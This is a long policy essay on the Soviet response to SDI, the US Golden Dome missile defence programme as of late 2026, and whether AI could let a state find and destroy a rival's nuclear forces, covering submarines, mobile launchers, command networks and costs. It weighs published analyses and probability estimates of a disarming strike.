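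By then the government preferred a cheaper answer. Two days after the Reykjavik summit the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield, and in the summer of 1987 it approved two programmes. The first would have helped missiles to get through:

- Faster-burning engines would shorten the time in which the defence could see and hit a rising missile.
- Rotating the missile and coating it in heat-absorbing material would spread and weaken a laser's effect.
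- Heavy missiles would split early in flight into as many as eight or ten separate stages, giving the defence more targets.
- Decoys, manoeuvring warheads and gliding warheads would make interception harder later on.

The second programme would have attacked the shield's satellites. Soviet officials estimated that it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 makes it look misleadingly cheap, because that package covered almost every Soviet space project, including the Mir space station. Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are unreliable. Even so, most countermeasures used proven technology, which suggests that SDI would have failed Nitze's test of cost.

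The Soviet Union never deployed the main countermeasures for its missiles. It planned to use them if the United States left the ABM Treaty or talks on missile cuts failed. Podvig argues that having this option gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate. At Reykjavik, they offered far-reaching cuts but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. In 1987, they effectively dropped their demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. This counts against the popular belief that SDI frightened or bankrupted the Soviet Union into concessions. Podvig found no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered trading its strategic missiles for limits on SDI, or that its response to SDI noticeably increased its military spending.

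Podvig's account contains no Soviet proposal to use force before the American shield was ready. That is significant because the papers he used cover the years when fear of SDI was at its height. It is not conclusive, however, because Kataev worked on weapons programmes and arms control, and a plan for war would probably have been kept in the General Staff's files.

### Why Moscow did not strike

The Soviet Union stood to lose its ability to retaliate, which mattered far more to it than Kennedy's freedom of action in Asia had mattered to the United States. But its own experts said the loss was at least 15 years away and might never come. It could restore its deterrent for a small fraction of the shield's cost. It could also bargain, since the ABM Treaty was still in force and the US Congress was divided over SDI. Attacking the United States, by contrast, would have brought retaliation from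 thousands of warheads, many on submarines the Soviet navy could not find.

The case refutes the claim that a nuclear power will attack once it expects a rival to neutralise its deterrent. Soviet leaders held that expectation, or said they did, and responded by designing better missiles. They were also completing Perimeter, a command system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed them. The case does not refute the theory of preventive war, because Powell's model would not predict war when power was shifting so slowly or when war would be so destructive.

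The outcome might have been different if SDI had gone further. Soviet designers were working on interceptors that could reach satellites in orbit, and at one point officials discussed deploying as many as 100. If the United States had begun to assemble a working missile defence in space, Moscow could have shot at its satellites without killing any Americans on the ground. Assured retaliation does least to deter limited attacks like this, and Nitze had already called the target tempting. The United States never put the weapons in orbit, so Soviet leaders never had to decide whether to attack them.

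## Golden Dome and the Russian and Chinese response

The United States is again planning to put interceptors in orbit. On 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. He called it Iron Dome for America, after the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, and soon renamed it Golden Dome.

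The ABM Treaty no longer constrained Trump, because President George W. Bush had withdrawn from it in 2002, saying that the United States urgently needed protection from North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Bush and his successors installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. In 2016, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), Congress deleted the word "limited" from its description of the threat that American defences should meet. Trump later told the Pentagon to plan for attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China.

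### The programme in late 2026

Trump's order calls for defences on land, at sea and in space. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego (2026) point out in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that it also calls for ways to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. The two physicists also led the American Physical Society's study, so the article and the study are not independent.

Trump originally promised a fully operational shield before he leaves office in January 2029. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, announced a more modest start. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he plans two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon will connect existing systems to stop an attack by a country such as North Korea, or a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders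 before they can order retaliation. The second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as laser weapons.

Estimates of the cost differ enormously:

| Who made the estimate | Cost | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | about three years | a shield he called nearly 100 percent effective |
| General Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | ten years | the Pentagon's own design, which is largely secret |
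| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years | a notional system that would carry out Trump's order |
| American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank | $3.6 trillion | 20 years | a robust system, including running costs and replacements |

Federal News Network's *Trump administration could pour trillions into Golden Dome* (2026) reports the last estimate and adds that the same institute thought $175 billion would buy a defence against a handful of missiles at best. Guetlein says outside analysts do not understand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on it, so nobody outside the government can check whether the $185 billion system would do what Trump ordered. In November 2026 Senate appropriators called for an independent estimate.

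Interceptors in orbit account for more than 60 percent of the Budget Office's figure, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. They are the least developed part of the programme. Twelve companies, including SpaceX and Lockheed Martin, are competing for prizes and contracts worth up to $3.2 billion. In August 2026 all twelve passed the first of four milestones, which involved only ground tests. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* describes plans for flight tests starting in 2027, a final attempt in 2029 to destroy a missile in flight, and purchases from 2030. On that schedule, the United States will complete the first stage of Golden Dome before it knows whether the orbiting interceptors work.

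Funding problems could delay the schedule. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader doubts will pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that appropriators proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead. Guetlein warned in August that the dispute put the programme at risk, but his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with money already committed.

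### Why so many interceptors

An intercontinental missile is easiest to see in its boost phase, while its engines are burning and its warheads are still attached. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and the newer, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170. The American Physical Society modelled both missiles but not Russian or Chinese ones, which are more numerous and more sophisticated.

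In the study's model, sensors detect a Hwasong-15 with confidence 45 seconds after launch. Computers need another 20 seconds to work out where it is going, so an interceptor leaves its satellite at 65 seconds. It has to hit the missile by 285 seconds, which gives it 220 seconds to reach a missile about 1,000 kilometres away.

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth as it turns beneath them, so they cannot stay over North Korea. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers less than 1 percent of the belt over which the satellites are spread, so about 99 in every 100 interceptors are out of reach at any moment. The physicists calculated that the United States would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to always have one within reach of a single Hwasong-15.

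A faster-burning missile such as the Hwasong-18 is much harder to intercept. The interceptor has only 120 seconds to fly and spends about 40 of them reaching full speed. It can travel roughly half as far as it could against a slower-burning missile, so it covers about a quarter of the area, and the United States needs four times as many interceptors.

Launching several missiles together again multiplies the number of interceptors required, because the defence needs one within reach of each missile. The satellites' motion brings new interceptors overhead after about 200 seconds, so the defence could handle launches one at a time if they were at least that far apart, but the attacker decides the spacing.

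| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic about the defence because they assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. They also leave Alaska and many northern cities unprotected. The Congressional Budget Office used different assumptions but arrived at a system of similar scale, with 7,800 interceptors able to engage ten targets at once. It concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even this system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

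The American Physical Society estimated that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch. An attacker could add another missile to the salvo for about $20 million, and the defender would have to spend around 1,000 times as much to keep up. The system therefore fails Nitze's cost test by a wide margin. Commercial rockets have already made launches far cheaper than the study assumed, but manufacturing costs would still have to fall enormously, with or without AI, to close the gap.

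### Decoys and the last minute of flight

Warheads launched from North Korea coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes after the engines stop. The defence has more time in this midcourse phase, but the attacker can use decoys. A metal-coated plastic balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the balloon down. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a similar balloon. If the defence cannot tell the warhead from the decoys, it has to shoot at all of them.

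A single warhead with ten convincing decoys could use up all 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, because their crews would fire four or five at each suspicious object. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and as of 2021 none of the tests had included complex countermeasures. An attacker could also blind many of the radars that track the warheads by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere.

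Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the physicists' conclusion when an earlier edition of the study appeared. The agency may know of better results that are secret, but the public test record gives little reason to expect success against an enemy using good decoys.

In the last minute of flight, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, interceptors can protect only small areas. Protecting leaders in Washington therefore looks more achievable than protecting a whole country. In War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the first of their two articles, Lamb and Grego estimate that even a limited Russian or Chinese strike meant to coerce the United States might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. They think that even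 attempting to protect selected command sites and cities from a limited attack would require scores of improved defence systems.

### What AI is supposed to do

In April 2026 Guetlein promised a shield that would be "layered, integrated, and automated". The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said it would draw on American innovation "from artificial intelligence to the commercial space industry". These remarks, reported in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026), show an intention to use AI, but neither official specified any tasks for it in tracking missiles or choosing targets.

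More is known about the effort to link sensors and weapons that different services bought separately. AMAC, an advocacy group that supports the project, reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had tested the connections twice and begun work on a first site in Virginia (*Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*). The article also describes an army exercise that sent radar data about 9,000 miles by satellite and used software that helps commanders choose the best sensor and weapon for each threat. Such software can be highly automated without using advanced AI.

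Faster computing would help the orbiting interceptors somewhat. The physicists allow 15 seconds to calculate the course of a Hwasong-18. If AI cut that time to almost zero, each interceptor could fly about 15 percent further, and the number needed against ten missiles would fall from 16,000 to about 12,000. AI might also get better at telling warheads from decoys, but only where the sensors record some difference between them.

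### The arguments for and against the shield

Supporters of Golden Dome say that Russia and China started the competition. *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (Peters, 2025), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that both countries want to constrain American freedom of action and are building missiles that threaten the American homeland. It cites fractional orbital bombardment, in which a weapon travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit and can approach from an unexpected direction.

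Guetlein's aim for 2028 is easier to justify than Trump's. An enemy might hope that a few missiles would kill the president or frighten the government into giving way. If a shield could stop that few, the enemy would have to launch many, and retaliation would be much more certain. Protecting leaders also protects a country's ability to launch a second strike, and a president who expects to survive the first warheads has less need to launch on warning.

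Lamb and Grego argue that even a useless shield can make nuclear war more likely, because rivals plan against what it may become. Golden Dome has a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and aims to stop every missile, so Russia and China have reason to prepare for it to work, even if physicists are right to expect it to fail. They could add warheads and missiles, build weapons that go round the shield, or prepare to attack it. The American Physical Society similarly argues that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is almost perfect, but affects the arms race from the start.

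They also expect interceptors in orbit to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to error. In the study's calculations, allowing 30 seconds for a decision more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuelled missiles, so a government trying to save money would have good reason to let computers decide. During a crisis, a computer might mistake a Russian space launch for an attack and destroy the rocket.

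The plan to destroy missiles before launch also makes the shield look more threatening. Even a shield that lets some missiles through can be useful against the few left after a first strike, and the American Physical Society acknowledges that some may value a limited defence because it would make an American preventive or pre-emptive attack easier. Guetlein's first stage adds little to this danger because it mostly connects weapons the United States already has, but thousands of interceptors in orbit would add much more.

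Lamb and Grego are less convincing when they say that the project will "almost certainly" increase the nuclear threat to the United States. Whether it does depends on what Russia and China would have built without it, and both had begun expanding or modernising their forces years earlier.

### What came before Golden Dome

In March 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons, including Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. All three avoid the high, predictable path that midcourse interceptors are designed for. Putin described them as a response to Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Avangard entered service in 2019. In October 2025 Putin announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon, seven years after he had shown them to the public.

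China's build-up also began before Trump's order. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 analysts using commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos in the deserts of northern China. That summer China tested a glider that travelled part of the way round the world in orbit. Russia's stockpile, by contrast, has stayed at roughly 4,300 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases.

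*Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, answers Moscow's and Beijing's complaints by pointing out that both had been expanding their forces for years. Golden Dome therefore did not start the build-up, but missile defence in general may still have contributed, because Putin described the 2018 weapons as a response to an earlier American shield. China's motives are harder to separate. It had reason to worry about both American missile defences and accurate American conventional weapons, and it may simply want an arsenal that matches its growing power.

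New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and would have done so even without Golden Dome. Signed in 2010, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though he said Russia would keep to the limits.

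### What answers it

Russia and China criticised Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, after Putin met Xi Jinping. Chatham House's *Trump's Golden Dome plan threatens to fuel a new arms race* (2025) quotes them calling it "deeply destabilizing". They accused the United States of ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and objected to plans to destroy missiles before launch. Andropov had made similar criticisms of SDI in 1983. China has separately complained that the project would turn space into a war zone.

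Russian policy is most clearly connected to Golden Dome through New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. He warned that American interceptors in space could make Russia abandon the offer. The two governments did not turn the offer into a binding agreement.

Russia could now respond quickly by loading undeployed warheads from its stockpile onto missiles, many of which have room for more. Lamb and Grego think it may do so to be certain of overwhelming an American shield. Russia would need no new technology for this, and could do it long before the second stage of Golden Dome is ready. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider effective countermeasures "within easy reach" of Russia and China.

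### Building more or acting early

As far as is known, Russia and China have responded to Golden Dome only with diplomacy and preparation. Neither has attacked any part of the system or publicly threatened a first strike to prevent its completion. They are repairing their deterrents, as the Soviet Union planned to do when it designed missiles that could get past SDI.

Russia has little cause to act early. A layer of interceptors that can engage ten targets at once would do little against Russia's deployed strategic warheads, which number about 1,700, even if it worked perfectly. China has more to fear. If an American first strike destroyed nine tenths of a Chinese force of 600 warheads, 60 would remain, and a shield that stopped 20 or 30 of them would cut China's retaliation by a third to a half. China is responding by building more missiles and silos. According to the Pentagon, China is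 also moving towards launch on warning, despite the risk of launching in response to a false alarm.

Russia and China also have time to respond. The United States does not plan its final test of an orbiting interceptor until 2029, and the programme's second stage will take until at least 2035. Extra warheads and decoys can probably defeat the system, whereas attacking American territory to prevent its deployment would bring nuclear retaliation.

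As with SDI, the satellites would be a more tempting target, especially early on, when the United States had only a few interceptors in orbit. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. If the officials were right, this work began before Golden Dome. Building such a weapon is also still preparation rather than early action. Using it would do serious harm to Russia and China too, since radiation from a nuclear explosion in low orbit would damage their satellites as well as American ones.

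## Could AI take away a state's ability to retaliate?

Golden Dome would act mainly on missiles already in flight. A country that could destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons before launch would need a much smaller shield, and AI might help by finding hidden forces or cutting them off from their commanders. The case for acting early depends on this possibility, because a state whose deterrent will survive is not running out of time to act.

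Analysts disagree about how likely AI is to take away a state's ability to retaliate. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, so that a country with a large lead in AI could afford everything a disarming strike requires. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more sceptical. In March 2026 they said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence would probably survive, but that the effort to preserve it could start an arms race.

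### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 300 targets, including silos, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and submarines, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of destroying each target is p, the chance of destroying all of them is p³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that nothing survives |
|---|---|---|
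| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even with a 99 percent chance against every target, the attacker would leave something to retaliate with 19 times out of 20.

Firing several missiles at each target makes up for unreliable missiles. If each has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, four together have a 99.99 percent chance, provided their failures are independent. Extra missiles do not help against a launcher the attacker has not found.

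The formula assumes that attacks fail independently, but one fault can make many fail at once. A flaw in the guidance software could make hundreds of missiles miss. A good decoy could fool the system that analyses satellite images wherever the rival used it. Suppose the attacker has a 99.983 percent chance of destroying each target if its detection system works, but there is a 20 percent chance that the rival has fooled the whole system. The attacker's chance of destroying every target drops from 95 percent to 76 percent, and if the deception has worked, much of the rival's arsenal may survive.

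Shared causes can also favour the attacker. If the attacker with a 99 percent chance against each target also has an even chance of silencing the rival's command network, so that surviving crews never receive an order, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 percent to about 52 percent. If it also has a shield that stops 80 percent of warheads, and each surviving target launches only one, the chance rises to about 77 percent. Combining imperfect methods therefore helps the attacker a great deal, but still leaves it with a nearly one in four chance of nuclear retaliation.

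Missing a submarine would be far worse for an attacker than missing a truck. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, of which 40 would get through the same shield. The United States has only 14 missile submarines, which carry about 70 percent of its deployed deterrent, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. An attacker would therefore have few submarines to find, but would need to find all of them.

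How much these odds matter depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 targets, there is a 92 percent chance that five or fewer survive. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether destroying all but a few weapons is useful. Most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That difference matters to a leader who already expects nuclear war, but one considering a preventive attack would be comparing the loss of two cities with the loss of none.

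### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. An attacker would have to find every one at about the same time, across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean.

AI could help find submarines by combining traces that are too faint to mean much separately. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a small wake that radar satellites may detect in the right conditions. Software could compare these signs with recordings from thousands of underwater microphones. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which might detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would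 detect submarines only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow them between sightings.

A submarine sighting goes out of date quickly. After six hours, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres, and an attacker without a newer sighting would have to use many warheads to cover it. Most underwater drones cannot stay at sea for long, and they have trouble communicating over a distance without revealing their position. Covering the oceans would take enormous numbers of them, some in waters where the rival's navy could sabotage them.

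The defender can also confuse the search, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, describes drones that could imitate the sound of a submarine the enemy thinks it has identified. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can use the same new sensors and drones to protect its own submarines from pursuers. This suits Russia and China, whose submarines generally stay close to home. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

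Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet ones did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could often track them because they were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. It eventually built quieter submarines and kept more of them in defended waters near home. The United States never came close enough to tracking them all to make a disarming strike possible, and the Soviet Union never responded to its vulnerability by attacking.

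Cote (2019) warns against generalising about submarines' safety, which depends on who owns them, who is looking for them and what technology each side has. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* expects the countries with the best computing and robotics to get better at detecting submarines first, and the other major powers to catch up later. Submarines therefore seem more likely to be vulnerable for a few years than to become permanently easy to find.

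### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they can scatter over roads and forests in a crisis. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an image-recognition system. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

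Even so, the attacker has to know where each truck will be when the warhead lands. Crews can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move in short bursts between shelters. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald models a search that combines several kinds of sensor, including satellite radar, which works through cloud. He finds that simple changes in how crews operate can easily protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could keep them safe into the near future.

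Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads or build trucks that look and behave like launchers. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, although that would be highly provocative. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, so Winter-Levy thinks a lagging state would have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

Mobile launchers have this protection only when they are out on the road. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime both countries keep their launchers in garrisons and most missile submarines are in port. He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind because the attacker would have to search for only the handful of submarines at sea. It would also have to hit everything else before the rival could launch on warning, perhaps with missiles fired from close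 to the coast, which could arrive in about ten minutes.

Peacetime is also when leaders have the least reason to risk nuclear war. A rival that fears a first strike can remove much of the opportunity for one by sending more launchers and submarines out on patrol, but dispersing forces in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack.

### Command networks

An attacker that could not destroy every weapon might try to block the order to use the rest. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, airborne command posts, and radio networks. AI could help to locate mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks it would matter most in cyberattacks. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is very good at finding flaws in software. He thinks an outright takeover of a warning system is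 unlikely, but that AI could find ways to delay warnings or make officers doubt them.

Software cannot overcome the physical protection of some parts of these systems. Command bunkers 700 metres underground could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing where they are is little help. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because a failed test might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model of the network, built from what it knew about one of the rival's best-kept secrets. It might also have to maintain its access for months or years, during which the rival could discover it.

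Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that disabling a command network would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He recommends air-gapping (keeping a system physically separate from outside networks) and sending orders with random codes printed on paper that only the sender and receiver hold. Britain gives its submarine commanders a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same purpose.

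Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an enemy discovers them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection. He wants to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which he thinks must remain with the president.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they are launched. It cites government documents, contracting records and remarks by commanders, which are good evidence that the military is interested in using AI this way. It also compares these plans with the precise strikes on Iran's leaders in 2026, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so those strikes show little about what such operations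 could achieve against Russia or China.

Command networks are the hardest of these targets to assess, because governments keep the networks' weaknesses and repairs secret. A cyberattack that delayed a response by an hour could greatly help an attacker that already knew where the weapons were. Without that knowledge, the cyberattack would achieve little and might provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

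### Would AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have been mainly financial. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the shield fails Nitze's cost test. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state still paid $1 million for a missile, the shield would pass. The same logic applies to satellites and underwater drones.

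He thinks such savings are plausible because aerospace companies spend so much on mental work. He cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production. He also cites the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

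These figures fall short of a tenfold saving. Even if AI made all research and administration free, production costs would remain, and the two companies' total spending would fall only by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to cut production costs by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale expects some savings there, because production includes engineers' time and components whose price reflects design and testing. He also expects larger savings on military products than on commercial ones, because military manufacturers spend more on documentation and security.

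Research takes up so much of these budgets partly because the companies build few rockets. Pimpale imagines a shield of about 100,000 interceptors in space. A manufacturer could spread the cost of research over that many interceptors, so cheaper research would save little on each one. AI would save more on projects that need new designs in small numbers. It might also improve factories, but Pimpale deliberately leaves progress in robotics out of his forecast.

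His assumptions about AI are modest. He assumes it will do most programming and routine office work by the mid-2030s, whereas Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task by the end of 2027. The doubtful step in his argument is that cheap design will lead to cheap hardware.

A tenfold saving would not be enough for a shield against a full attack. The American Physical Society estimates that a defender would need about 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop a single Hwasong-18. Even if each cost only $100,000, as in Pimpale's example, they would cost $160 million, 160 times as much as his $1 million missile. Pimpale's shield would have an easier task because it would only have to stop the missiles that a first strike had missed, but that would also make it useless if the first strike went badly.

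More accurate missiles could also weaken the moral objections to a strike, which mattered to American leaders in 1950. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on improvements in accuracy, and argues that attackers could use much smaller warheads with little or no fallout. He thinks this might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But small warheads have to land almost exactly on their targets. Winter-Levy says most unclassified studies assume that the attacker will instead bombard the whole area where a mobile launcher might be, which would kill far more people.

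Pimpale estimates that the leading state would need two to five years to break its rival's deterrent after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The rival could use that time to build more missiles, but each new silo might cost more than the leader spends on the weapons to defeat it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that even three years would be more than enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the leader's unfinished shield.

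Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a state filling the oceans with sensors or launching thousands of satellites. They might not notice if it suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already had. A hidden advance like that would leave the threatened state no time to repair its deterrent, but also no evidence on which to base an early attack. A visible project would give it both evidence and several years to respond.

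Even after a sudden breakthrough, an attacker would have to test the new system, write plans around it and persuade leaders to trust it. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it. Acting on that claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of warheads.

### What superintelligence could not do

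Most of Fearon's argument would hold even if military hardware became very cheap. He thinks asking what superintelligence could not do is more useful than imagining what it might do. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chose the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, it could not predict the direction, at least until the order went out. Events that depend on huge numbers of hidden interactions, such as the escalation of a war, would also remain unpredictable.

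A disarming strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly together, on the first attempt, while the enemy tried to stop them. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because nobody could run a realistic test. This objection applies fully to destroying all the targets at once, but less strongly to finding them, since a navy can follow submarines every day in peacetime and check how often it loses them.

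Fearon also argues that even a perfect missile shield would not end deterrence, because nuclear warheads need not travel by missile. A state that had lost confidence in its missiles could use underwater drones such as Russia's Poseidon, or hide small nuclear weapons inside the rival's territory. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against its airfields. Hiding nuclear weapons would also be dangerous for the state that did it, since the rival might find one and treat it as an act of war. A desperate state might still take that risk, and the rival could never be sure that it had not.

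Fearon allows that AI might make a first strike more effective if the rival's forces stayed as they are now, but he expects the threatened state to respond, at a speed that would depend on its politics and organisation. He makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a rival's officers or leaders, for which he has no answer. He suggests that a state in that position would have worse problems than losing its deterrent.

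In a 2023 book, RAND researcher Edward Geist examined the search for hidden weapons. According to *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist argues that total awareness is unattainable because reasoning under uncertainty is difficult. He expects AI to improve detection, but also to improve deception through what he calls "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine faked images, false signals and misleading radar echoes to make an enemy's picture of the battlefield unreliable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* concludes that such machines could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

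Another admiring review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* sums up the book's argument in its title, "More Data Is Not the Answer" (Lin, 2025). More sensors give an attacker more information, but they also give the defender more ways to feed it false information. The defender has the advantage because it needs only a few deceptions to work, so the attacker has to see through all of them.

According to Fearon, Geist also makes the stronger claim that results in computer science show even an extremely advanced computer could not combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right, because a problem that is impossible to solve perfectly in every case can still have a good approximate solution in a particular one. A good approximation might be enough to find most of an arsenal, but it is much less likely to give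 99.98 percent certainty about each weapon.

### Russia, China and smaller arsenals

A disarming strike on Russia would have to destroy the most weapons, spread across silos, trucks, submarines and aircraft. But Russia has almost no advanced AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to depend on openly available models several years behind the best. He therefore treats Russia only as a possible target, and thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike.

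China has fewer warheads and less developed sea-based forces than Russia or the United States. Its advantage is its AI industry, which Pimpale estimates is about seven months behind America's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it won the race to AGI. China could use its own AI to protect its forces, and each improvement would give it time to make the next. Pimpale accepts that a small lead would achieve little, but he thinks leads may grow once AI contributes heavily to its own development and governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies.

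The essay describes worse prospects for Russia. It predicts that a nuclear deterrent would give a state time, but that only a state with its own AI could use that time to strengthen its position. The United States and China might build self-replicating factories and grow so fast that Russia's economy and conventional forces became irrelevant. Russia might then collapse politically with its missiles intact, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

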